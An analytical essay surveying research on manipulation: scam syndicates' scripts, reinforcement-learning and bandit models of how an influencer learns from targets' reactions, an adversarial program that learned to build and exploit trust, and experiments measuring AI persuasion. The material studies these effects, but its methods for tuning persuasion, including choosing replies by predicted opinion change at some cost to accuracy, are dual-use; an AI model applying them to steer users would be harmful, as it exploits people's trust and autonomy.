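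The comparison was also uneven. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, each with its own pretext, and some people who would install the first would not want the second. The AI's character had already mentioned on the fifth day that he or she was helping a friend with the app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota, so they would probably have done better. Installing a free app for a friendly stranger in a university study is also a much smaller step than sending that stranger one's savings.

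The experiment shows that an AI can hold people's attention and gain their trust over a week when they have agreed to talk to it. It can't show how much the target's reactions contributed, because both partners received them. At the start of each day, the program summarized the previous day's conversation and added the summary to the agent's instructions, together with the most recent messages. The agent therefore had a record of each participant, much like the "key information" that workers collect in the compounds. The effect of that record could be tested by running the same agent with its memory wiped every night and counting how many people still installed the app.

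### Who holds the knowledge of people

Scripts leave more room than templates for people other than the author to contribute what they know. One worker in a compound played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The syndicate had chosen that industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it, and because a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money. The syndicate was using theory of mind to predict what a man would think and therefore wouldn't ask.

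A telephone fraudster may not know why his lines work, but this worker understood the choice of character well enough to explain it to an interviewer. Training passes on some of the reasons behind the scripts, and operators who talk to targets every day presumably learn things that are not in the playbook. Trafficked workers have little reason to share what they learn, but their managers see the results and refine the scripts.

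The syndicate keeps some of what an operator learns about a target. Several operators often play the same character, and a senior specialist takes over at the end, so the facts about the target must be in a form that one person can pass to another. Unlike the cold reader in the earlier test, who had to leave the room and predict what the sitter would do, a newcomer who has never contacted the target can read the notes and continue the relationship.

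A process that keeps whatever works can also produce effective methods without anyone understanding why they work. A gang that copied only the letters that made money could arrive at the Nigerian letter without anyone having thought of Herley's argument. Managers in the compounds already collect and distribute the AI instructions that have worked best. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built records who clicks, so that the results can guide later emails. In both cases, people wrote the first versions.

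How quickly such a process learns depends on what it counts. In the example of the two letters, the fraudster would notice within days that the plausible one was bringing more replies than he could handle, but he would need much longer to find out which letter reaches more victims. Even if both letters were equally good at finding victims, a gap as large as the one between 80 and 60 would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Clicks are far more common than payments, so a phisher who counts clicks learns faster, but only about what makes people click.

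The syndicates do not leave the last stage to scripts. Insiders said that it calls for improvisation and careful reading of the target's emotions, and that managers give it only to their most skilled people, who have both notes on the target and the target's live reactions. This is good evidence that experienced criminals think the last stage needs skilled people, but weaker evidence that it does, because they have a lot of money at stake by then and little reason to test how well a beginner with a script would do.

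## How much a manipulator can learn from reactions alone

Someone might reply that the syndicates' skilled staff and their notes on the target only save time, and that anyone who can see a target's reactions could get the same result by trial and error. The argument runs as follows:

1. To manipulate someone, an influencer only needs to find a next move that makes the target more likely to comply.
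2. The target's reactions show which moves do that.
3. A learner can follow reactions without representing what the target believes or wants.
4. So an influencer with a feedback channel needs no model of the target.

Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic, seems to support this, since he responded to his questioners' head movements without knowing what they were thinking. But his questioners wanted him to stop at the right number, while a manipulator usually wants something that the target does not.

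### Two meanings of compliance

"Compliance" could mean what the target does next or what she does in the end. These differ in a romance-baiting scam, where the scammer may let the target withdraw her early gains so that she sends more later. A scammer who sought only the next payment would never allow the withdrawal.

The argument that an influencer can learn enough from reactions alone holds straightforwardly only when the next reaction is itself what the influencer wants, such as a click, a signature or a tip. In a long con, the target's reactions do show which moves increase compliance at the next step, but increasing it at every step isn't enough. If compliance instead means the final payment, finding the moves that increase it is enough, but the target's reactions on the day may not reveal which moves those are.

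### Learning with and without a model

The claim that a learner can follow reactions without representing beliefs comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. Model-free learning means learning which action pays from its results, without learning to predict how the world or the person works. The learner keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after each try:

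new score = old score + step × (result − old score)

Suppose a salesman gives flattery a score of 0.5. He counts a smile as 1 and a frown as 0, and after each reaction he moves the score a tenth of the way toward that number. A smile raises the score to 0.55, and a frown after that lowers it to 0.495. He mostly uses the move with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

Model-based learning means learning what tends to follow each action and using that to plan. Suppose the salesman has learned that a stranger buys 10% of the time if he simply asks, that flattery makes a stranger friendly 60% of the time, and that friendly people buy 30% of the time. He can work out that flattering strangers and then asking the friendly ones succeeds 18% of the time, even if he has never tried the two together. A model-free learner would have to try the whole sequence many times to learn this. If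 flattery became less effective, the salesman could change one number in his model, while the model-free learner would have to fail repeatedly before its score for flattery fell.

Model-free learners can still learn sequences of actions. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a score for each action in each situation. Each update to a score counts the immediate result and the best score available in the next situation. Over many repetitions, flattery that leads to sales therefore gets a higher score. The scores don't represent anyone's beliefs, so a manipulator can learn such a sequence by following reactions alone.

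Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, trace the broader hope behind this approach to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by responding to what it perceives. Applied to cold reading, this would mean that the reader doesn't need a mental model of the sitter because he can observe her directly.

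Such a learner still depends on whoever chose its possible moves and decided to score a smile as 1, just as the click program depends on its copywriters.

### The bandit problem

In the bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it can discover only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which pay out at different rates that the gambler doesn't know. Trying a new machine may waste a coin, but staying with the favourite may mean missing a better one. The click program faces the same problem when it chooses among message variants.

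Small differences take a lot of tries to find. Suppose 5% of a website's visitors click on one variant and 6% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the website would have to show each variant to about 8,000 people. A large website can do that in a day, but nobody can try 16,000 moves on one person. Even if one move works half the time and another a quarter of the time, a manipulator would need to try each about 55 times to tell them apart as reliably.

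A person can also leave, which a slot machine cannot. Suppose one of eight approaches works on a given target and all eight are equally likely to be the one. They might include flattery, pity, fear of loss and the promise of a secret. Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the contact. An influencer who tries the approaches one by one reaches the third, for example, only if the target stayed after two failures. The chance of success is:

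(1/8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷) = (1/8) × (1 − 0.8⁸) / 0.2 ≈ 52%

If only one of eight approaches works on a given target, an influencer with a single try would succeed with 12.5% of targets. Seeing the reaction and trying again helps a great deal, but how much depends heavily on the target's patience. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the contact, the influencer would succeed with about 25% of targets. With 100 possible approaches and a 20% chance of losing the target after each failure, the figure would be about 5%.

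Suppose the influencer can first ask three harmless yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target lives alone. Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, so if each set goes with a different approach, the influencer knows the right approach before trying any.

| What the influencer does | Chance of success | What the influencer must know or remember |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an approach at random each time | 42% | Nothing |
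| Tries each approach once | 52% | Which approaches have already failed with this target |
| Asks three questions and gets true answers | 100% | Which questions to ask, and which approach goes with which answers |
| Asks three questions, each with a 10% chance of a false answer | 90% | The same |

In the last row, the influencer starts with the approach the answers indicate, which is right 73% of the time. If it fails, he tries the approaches that would fit if one answer had been false.

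The answers are reactions too, but the influencer has to know which questions to ask. Nearly everyone gives the same answer when asked whether they want to be happy. People give different answers when asked whether their front door is green, but the difference doesn't affect what persuades them. Knowing which questions reveal differences that do affect persuasion is itself a general model of people. The ten-percentage-point difference between the first two rows comes from remembering what has failed with this target, which is a very limited model of that individual.

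An influencer who meets many targets can learn part of this from reactions. Suppose he knows the three questions but not which approach works for which answers, and everyone who gives the same answers responds to the same approach. For each set of answers, he has to rule out an average of 3.5 wrong approaches. Each failure has a 20% chance of losing the target, so he loses an average of 0.7 targets per set, or 5.6 across all eight sets. After that he never fails. Without the questions, he would go on losing 48% of his targets.

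A manipulator uses the reactions of many targets to build a general model of how different kinds of people respond, which he then uses on the next target.

### What limits feedback

Learning from real targets is harder than in the example, where every reaction arrives at once and a failed approach does not affect the others.

A manipulator gets only a limited number of reactions from one person. One that pools reactions across people, as the click program does, gets far more, and so does a language model that learns from the approval of millions of users. But a manipulator can learn about a particular person from pooled reactions only if it also has some way of sorting people.

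**Delayed or false reactions.** In a con that lasts three months, the influencer may send hundreds of messages and receive one result, so he can't tell which messages mattered. If he relies on earlier signs, such as affectionate replies, he learns only how to get more of them, like the phisher who counts clicks. Random false answers do little harm in the example above, but a target who has seen through the con and is playing along can give every sign of success until the end.

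A manipulator cannot undo some moves. Someone who has caught him in a lie will treat everything he says afterwards differently, whereas a slot machine is the same after a losing play. A phishing gang can move on to someone else, but a fraudster who needs one particular company treasurer to release the money has to get most things right without practising on that person.

**False beliefs that must last.** Suppose a con has ten steps, with four possible moves at each, only one of which fits the story. If the target's reaction shows immediately whether each move was right, the influencer needs at most 40 tries. If only the final payment shows whether the moves were right, the influencer may have to search up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences.

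Keeping up a false belief is harder to learn from reactions alone. A man who says he is a widower on Monday and mentions his wife's birthday party on Friday may get a friendly reply both times, and the target might not notice the contradiction until he asks for money weeks later. If he keeps track of what she believes, he can avoid the mistake without waiting for a reaction. A rule such as "check the character's biography before replying" would also prevent it, but like a telephone script, the rule depends on its author's understanding.

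A manipulator who starts with a con that already works and changes one step at a time needs less trial and error, but someone has to supply that con.

### The good regulator theorem

Two theorems seem to prove that success requires a model. The older one, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), concerns regulators, which act to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. Events in the system and the regulator's responses together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible.

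Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to an event in two different ways that lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the designer can keep one and drop the others without loss. This leaves a table with one response for each event, which they call a model.

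If a model is just a table that lists a response to each event, a cold reader who continues when the sitter nods and changes the subject when she frowns has a model of her. So did Clever Hans of his questioners. The table could even list the same response for every event, as a form letter does, if no other response did better. Richens and colleagues object that such a rule is no evidence that the regulator knows anything about its environment.

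The theorem is also narrower than its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they consider these needlessly complex. Their proof covers only the best possible regulators, so it doesn't apply to an influencer who succeeds with half of his targets. They also measure success by how steady the outcome is, so a psychic who made every sitter storm out would count as a perfect regulator. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the argument that reactions are enough.

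Conant and Ashby draw a more relevant distinction before the proof. A cow's body can produce more heat in response to a drop in her blood temperature, but only after the drop has happened. Normally the nerves in her skin detect cold air first, and her body responds before her blood cools. Conant and Ashby conclude that regulation by error alone can never be perfect, because the error has to happen before the regulator can correct it. An influencer who relies only on reactions has the same problem. He learns that a guess was wrong only by making it, and in the example each wrong guess had a 20% chance of losing the target. General knowledge of people helps him avoid some of these errors, just as the nerves in the cow's skin help her avoid cooling.

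Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. They count an agent as a good regulator if, given a suitable start, it and its environment always stay within acceptable limits. But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop, which keeps a door open, as having a belief that never changes.

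On this account, asking whether an influencer has a model is less useful than asking how much the model changes with what the target does. A cold reader adjusts to the target's reactions, while a form letter stays the same. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a 2026 survey, still describes the term "world model" as ambiguous and notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as containing one.

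### Do general agents contain world models?

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. Their agent receives goals, such as reaching a certain state or passing through several states in order. The number of steps in a goal is its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent with different goals can then recover each true probability P with an error of at most:

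√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11 and about 0.07 for one that can handle goals of depth 101, so deeper goals require a more accurate model.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a hesitant customer is to agree after a compliment, and our only source is a competent sales agent. We ask the agent to compliment hesitant customers 100 times and let it choose between two goals, winning agreement at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent chooses "more than" when k is 5 and "at most" when k is 80, and it switches at around 30. We can therefore estimate the probability from its choices, even if the agent stores no table of probabilities.

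Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model had a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some of the goals.

They conclude that there is no model-free route to a general agent. If this applied to people, a model-free learner that became good at getting people to do many different things over many steps would have acquired a model of how they respond, whether or not anyone intended it to. This fits the influencer who lost 5.6 targets on average and ended up with a table.

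The theorem doesn't apply directly to people, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, that the probabilities stay the same, and that the agent sees the whole state. Someone who has discovered a fraud can't go back to not knowing about it, people become warier with experience, and nobody can see their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the agent is general, but a phishing gang needs to be good at only one thing and doesn't need to be able to make exactly 30 people out of 100 agree. Even where the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues say that it does not show that the agent uses its model to plan.

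*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, and for agents that can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. But an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the hidden part of the world. This exception covers a fraudster who cares only whether the money arrives, because he can observe the payment. The proof therefore doesn't show that he must know the hidden beliefs behind the target's behaviour. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents lost something by taking too long, as a fraudster does with an impatient target.

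Richens and colleagues prove an exception for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which they call myopic. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, an observer can't infer anything definite about any of the probabilities from its choices. A myopic salesman only needs to rank his tactics. If he prefers flattery to threats, flattery might work 90% of the time and threats 10%, or flattery 3% and threats 2%. Someone planning several steps ahead needs to know the actual probabilities, because a 3% chance of success later may not justify taking the first step.

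The click program is myopic in this sense because it chooses whichever variant is most likely to get a click now. The exception therefore covers the case where the argument works without difficulty, because the next reaction is what the influencer wants. This doesn't show that every long con requires a model, since a con artist with a single script and a single goal is not a general agent either.

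### An adversary trained on a model of people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that learned to steer people's choices. They first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a recurrent neural network, a program that updates an internal memory with each input, to predict what a person would choose next. A second program, the adversary, practised on this simulated person and was rewarded whenever it got the behaviour the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on volunteers online.

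| Task | What the adversary controlled | Did it see the person's choices? | People recorded for the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | When each square paid | Yes | 484 | 157 | Target square in 70% of choices, against 50% for an even split |
| Press a key for common signals but not for rare ones | The order of the signals | No | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
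| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | Yes | 232 | 209 (greedy version), 155 (fair version) | The greedy version earned more than random play; the fair version left a smaller gap between the players |

In the first task, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither square was better. It assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to notice.

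The adversary in the second task received no live feedback. It had learned from the simulated people that errors on the rare signals became more likely as the task went on, so it moved more of these signals towards the end. This manipulation followed a template based on a general model of people, and it had a small effect.

The third task most resembles a con. The person received 20 units in each round and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. The greedy version repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% to people who had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It had learned to give up money early to gain more later, as the scam syndicates do.

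Some features of the study support the argument that reactions are enough. The adversaries used model-free methods, including a version of Q-learning, so they learned by trial and error to build trust and then exploit it. The networks that simulated people were also very simple. According to the *Supplementary Information*, the one for the trust game had three memory cells and the one for human choices between squares had ten. These networks predicted what someone would do next, and nothing in their training required them to represent beliefs.

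Other features of the study by Dezfouli and colleagues count against the idea that a manipulator can learn enough from reactions alone. They say the adversary could in principle have learned from people directly, but that this was unfeasible because people are slow and it needed too many examples. In the first and third tasks, the network also tracked each person's choices during play and passed its internal state to the adversary, so it modelled the individual as well as people in general.

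The researchers also tested what happens when the model is wrong. They trained one adversary on simulated people and another on simulated Q-learners, then swapped the opponents. Against simulated people, the adversary trained on them got the target choice 76.4% of the time, while the one trained on Q-learners got it 58.1% of the time. Measured against an even split of 50%, training on the wrong opponent removed about 70% of the effect. The adversary trained on simulated people also lost most of its effect against Q-learners, getting the target choice 55.2% of the time. A model-free adversary can thus use a model it didn't build, and its success depends on how well that model fits the target.

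A larger competition suggests the same thing. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited academic teams to bias choices in the same two-option task, using either mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, who each made 100 choices. Loewenstein's *Towards Choice Engineering* reports that the approach based on mathematical models was the most effective. But both kinds of team started with knowledge of people. Even an entry that responded to each choice, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, relied on its designers' idea that people are drawn to patterns. It rewarded the target option in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when the person chose the other option.

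Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare their adversary with one trained directly on people, so their study does not prove that the simulated people were necessary. It does indicate how many reactions their method used. The adversary for the first task trained for up to 900,000 steps and could store 400,000 past choices. The 157 people it later faced made 100 choices each, which would have supplied only 15,700. A more efficient learner might need far fewer reactions, but these people chose between only two squares, and the adversary only had to decide which would give a reward.

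## AI persuasion with little knowledge of the individual

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they start every conversation with a detailed general model of people, whereas the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained relied on the choices of only a few hundred people. But a language model usually knows nothing about the person it is talking to beyond what that person types. This puts it in much the same position as a cold reader, and experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how well a model can persuade people with so little information.

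### A game in which telling everything fails

Moore and colleagues built a game called MindGames, in which a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the target knows and wants. The persuader and target discuss three policy proposals by text, and the persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one. Each proposal affects three things, which in a scenario about AI policy are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five and has her own likes and dislikes.

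The target at first prefers a different proposal from the persuader's, and would prefer a third if she knew everything. She switches to the persuader's choice only if she learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others.

In the invented example below, the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust equally. She adds a point for each one a proposal would increase, subtracts a point for each one it would decrease, and ignores effects she doesn't know about.

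| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Her score at first | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown to her) | +1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 (unknown to her) | +1 (unknown to her) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 (unknown to her) | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

She prefers C at first. The persuader wins by telling her that A would speed up development and that C would make models less safe. If he also mentions both advantages of B, she picks B.

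Random disclosure rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the attempt and five make no difference. If a persuader picks n facts at random, possibly repeating himself, his chance of winning is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never picking a fact that spoils the attempt. The part in brackets is the chance that picks from the other seven facts include both necessary ones. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, with six picks.

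In the game's revealed condition, the persuader sees a list of what the target knows and values, so one well-chosen message can win. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to learn this by asking questions and remembering the answers.

### o3 against human persuaders

Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

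In the first experiment, the target was a program. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information, accepted every fact it was given as true, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the target. The researchers assigned them likes and dislikes and offered them a dollar for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, and the persuader could try to change those values.

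| Target | Condition | o3 won | Human persuaders won | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes, people did better |
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes, o3 did better |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No (p = .10) |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes, o3 did better (p = .005) |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No (p = .58) |
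| People with their own views | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Yes, o3 did better (p = .013) |

Against the program, o3 was very good at using a description of the target's mind but no better than chance at obtaining one. In the hidden condition, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. Someone who disclosed five or six facts at random would win about as often as o3 did.

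Some of the human persuaders never won, and a few won every game. As a group, they did no better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, perhaps because they had trouble finding the two right facts even when the screen showed the target's mental state.

o3 may have failed in the hidden condition for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. Moore and colleagues point out that it might be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has learned. It may also be accustomed to people who help a conversation along, which the program never did.

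The results with human targets come from fewer games than the table suggests. The researchers discarded 229 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 276 of the 422 in the third. In most of these, the target's first choice was not the best one by her own values, which suggests she had misunderstood the task or the survey had measured her values wrongly. She made this choice before the persuader sent any messages, so the exclusions shouldn't favour either kind of persuader. But they left some groups very small, and the 94% for o3 comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

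Two findings from the third experiment are no longer significant under looser exclusion rules: the gap between o3's results in the revealed and hidden conditions, and the finding that seeing the target's mental state helped o3 more than it helped people. Under either set of rules, o3 outperformed people in the revealed condition and did better than chance in the hidden condition.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the program

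The large change is in the hidden condition, where o3 won 6% of games against the program but 51% against people playing a role. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts as each human target. It would have sided with o3 in only 2% of those games, and with the human persuaders also in 2%, although they won 34%. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders were winning people over by planning which facts to disclose.

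The human targets chose sensibly. Given the same facts, they made the choice the program would have made 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one the remaining 19% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the program kept its first choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, whereas a person could switch to please the persuader without losing anything.

People also gave away more about themselves. A target might ask which option would do most for the environment, revealing both what she valued and what she didn't know. A sitter helps a psychic in the same way when she answers a guess about a car crash by mentioning her brother. Although o3 was weak at eliciting information, it didn't need to do so when targets volunteered it. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time.

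But Moore and colleagues infer that persuaders also succeeded in ways that could not affect the program. If helpfulness explained everything, persuaders would have used the volunteered information to pick better facts, and those facts would have convinced the program too. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

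An influencer can therefore persuade people without planning theory of mind, at least over a short chat about policy. But o3 may still have used a model of people, because it had learned many arguments and some sense of which ones tend to work. It also had information about the individual, since it could see everything the target had written.

### Newer models

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested o1-preview, an older reasoning model, and supplied the human results for the first experiment. In it, people asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%. Progress from o1-preview to o3 did not remove the weakness, since o3 was no better at the hidden game.

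More recent work suggests that models are improving at related tasks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan a series of actions, without using conversational persuasion, that would leave other agents with particular beliefs, some true and some false. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, although changes in context affected it more than them. For some models, but not GPT-5, failing a question about an agent's beliefs predicted failing the matching task.

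The result makes o3's failure weak evidence about current systems, although a model that can plan what others will believe might still fail to ask a stranger what she wants.

### Conversations compared with single messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and the model tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

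Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the AI instead of talking with it. With GPT-4o, the conversation changed opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than the message did, and with GPT-4.5 by 3.60 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

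Besides being interactive, a conversation takes much longer than reading a 200-word message and leaves room for more information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive strategies were the ones whose conversations contained the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. If the claims caused this change, ten more of them would account for the whole advantage of GPT-4o's conversations over its own message. But the average conversation across all the models contained only 5.6 claims, so they are probably not the full explanation. People who talk to an AI also write down their own views and wait for an answer, which may make them pay more attention. The comparison therefore shows that conversation works better than a short message, but not how much of the gain comes from the AI seeing the person's reactions.

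Personal information had a much smaller effect. The researchers gave the models people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and also trained some models on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

The models in the comparison group could still read everything the person wrote during the conversation. This figure therefore shows that a file prepared in advance adds very little once a model has that feedback, not that knowing about the individual hardly matters. Similarly, a hot reader's research would matter much less if the reader could let the sitter talk.

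### Choosing replies by predicted effect

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a given reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

Choosing among candidate replies added 2.32 points for open-source models. A small model that could run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain averaged 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter as much. Training the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive past conversations, without choosing among replies,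 added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The predictor works like the influencer who loses a few targets while finding out which approach suits which answers, but it needed tens of thousands of conversations. It turns many people's reactions into a general model, then applies that model to one person's words. Nobody built beliefs or desires into it, and it learned only from how far opinions had moved by the end of each conversation. Training a chatbot on users' approval also pools many people's reactions, though it aims for approval rather than opinion change.

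Choosing replies in this way also reduced the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, and the models made more claims per conversation.

### Replaying one person's conversation to another

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need two groups who read the same words, with only one group able to influence what the AI wrote. Psychologists call this a yoked control. The experiment in which a cold reader repeats one sitter's reading to another works on the same principle.

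One person talks to the AI normally, and the software records each of the AI's messages. A second person, who starts with a similar opinion, also believes she is in a live conversation. Whatever she types, she receives the recorded messages in the same order and after the same delays. Both people read the same text and write replies. If opinions change more in the live conversations than in the recorded ones, the difference comes from the AI responding to what people wrote.

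Simply replaying the AI's messages from one conversation to a second person would exaggerate the value of feedback. If the second person asks about cost and receives a paragraph on crime, she may decide the AI is broken and stop listening. The experiment would then measure the harm done by irrelevant answers as well as the benefit of good ones. Some people would make sense of the irrelevant answers, as Garfinkel's students did with random advice, but probably not for seven turns.

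A third group would help. For these people, the software would search a large store of old conversations at each turn and find one in which somebody had written nearly the same thing. It would then send the reply that person had received. Nothing would compose a message for the participant, but the replies would mostly make sense. Three outcomes would be informative:

| Result | What it would suggest |
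|---|---|
| Live, matched and simple replay all do equally well | The conversation works as a long template, and reactions add nothing |
| Live and matched replay do equally well, and simple replay does worse | The AI has to recognise what kind of reply it has received, but needs no new response to the individual |
| Live does best, then matched replay | Fitting the message to this particular person adds something |

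*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), a study of single messages, comes close to the simple replay. Participants saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to the opposite profile were less effective. In the second, with 642, posts tailored to the reader were more effective. Participants could not reply to the posts, so the study shows the effect of matching or mismatching a message to its reader, but not the effect of feedback.

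### Studies in which personalisation helps, and conversation might not

Some smaller experiments favour personalisation more strongly. Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against GPT-4 or another person. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debater in about two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. This shows that GPT-4 is persuasive when it has that information. Measuring how much the information helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and those groups had only about 150 people each. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect much smaller effects with their far larger samples, so their figure of 0.43 points is probably the better guide to political conversation.

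Argyle and colleagues, in a study cited by Meguellati and colleagues, found that AI-written arguments changed attitudes but that personalisation added only modestly to a good generic message. Meguellati and colleagues' own results on advertising were similar. When AI and human writers both fitted advertisements to the reader's personality, people chose the AI's version 51.1% of the time, or about half. When both relied on general principles such as authority or scarcity, people chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore did best against human writers when it could draw on knowledge of people in general, although the two parts of the study used different advertisements and measured preferences rather than purchases.

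Evidence that conversation adds nothing is harder to interpret. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This result did not differ significantly between conversations and single messages, though format, model and topic together explained 82% of the variation between the studies. Because the analysis compared AI with people, it would not detect a benefit of conversation that made both more persuasive by the same amount. It could also have missed a real difference because it had only 12 results, five of them from conversations.

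Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuades people more than a short message does, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with recent smaller studies. Their experiments are large enough to outweigh those studies on this question, but they can't establish why conversation is more persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends mainly on reading the other person well, experienced persuaders should have an advantage over a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, an AI or a human persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders were debaters who chose the positions, researched them for about eight paid hours and earned more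 if they did well.

| Human persuaders (number) | Opinion change, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

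Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote more and cited more facts afterwards, but the improvement over their earlier results could have been due to chance.

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The slowed AI could still read everything the other person wrote, and its conversations had as many turns as before. So the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote, or how fast, and probably not from a better understanding of the person.

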